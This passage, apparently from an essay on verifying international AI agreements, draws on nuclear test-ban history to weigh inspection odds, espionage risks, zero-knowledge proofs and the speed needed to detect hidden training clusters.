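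Daley points out that neither three nor seven came from a technical calculation, but a calculation would not have settled the matter. Suppose there were 40 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one was a secret test, three inspections would have a 7.5% chance of catching it, and seven would have a 17.5% chance. If five were secret tests, the chances of catching at least one would rise to 34% and 64%. Whether the four extra inspections were worth a failed treaty depended on how many secret tests would matter and how badly the Soviet Union wanted to avoid exposure.

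More inspections would also have given the other side more opportunities to spy. Daley thinks the problem is worse for AI because the same cluster may serve customers, scientists and an intelligence agency. An inspector checking a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing and where the bottlenecks are. Better analysis software does not resolve the conflict, because improving its ability to spot forbidden runs also improves its ability to extract secrets from harmless data.

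In Daley's account, these pressures reinforce one another. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires still more access. Opponents of a test ban made this kind of demand by pointing to a real technique for muffling an explosion in a large underground cavity. They assumed it would work well under almost any conditions, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be.

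Daley mainly proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected state can confirm that only the answer about compliance leaves the site. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a hostile state. Zero-knowledge proofs suit declared runs well, because both sides know what to prove. They help much less with a search, because an inspector has to enter a suspect building to learn that it contains no AI chips, and may see whatever else is there.

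Panda and McKeon argue that without verification, uncertainty about a rival's capabilities can push a government into costly preparations. The graver the possible consequences, the harder it is to dismiss the worst case. American planners, for example, never stopped worrying about a Soviet first strike. Good verification should help governments avoid planning for the worst. By that standard, a search with a 60% chance of finding a hidden cluster may be well worth having, even though it leaves considerable doubt. Panda and McKeon also argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, not technical.

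Daley also wants agreements that allow for some doubt, so the two articles differ less than their emphasis suggests. The harder question is whether states can accept that doubt about AI. Harack and colleagues compare two earlier treaties. States spent decades working out how to verify compliance before they agreed to ban chemical weapons, but they banned biological weapons without a verification system, partly because the great powers did not expect secret violations to threaten them seriously. If a hidden AI project could give a country lasting dominance, governments would want far more assurance than if it only narrowed a gap. Daley accepts that if lasting dominance were possible, the leading country might not want an agreement at all.

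George Shultz, the US secretary of state, defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty to senators in 1988. He told them there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but judged the treaty's layers of checks good enough. Nobody has yet set a comparable standard for AI. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) take a step towards one in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which explores the scope for cooperation between the two countries. They discuss how to turn broad goals into specific claims that a Verifier could check by combining human oversight, proofs and infrastructure monitoring. They caution that these methods differ in maturity, and want research on them that both countries can trust.

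Joint research of this kind has worked before. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks that is too long for AI and proposes short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially, to measure what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

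Speed may be the most demanding requirement. Daley notes that if inspectors discover a run only after the state has trained and copied the model, they provide information but no warning. A cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a week, which is less time than governments would probably need to agree on an inspection. The Verifier would have to find the site during the months when the state is building it and installing chips.
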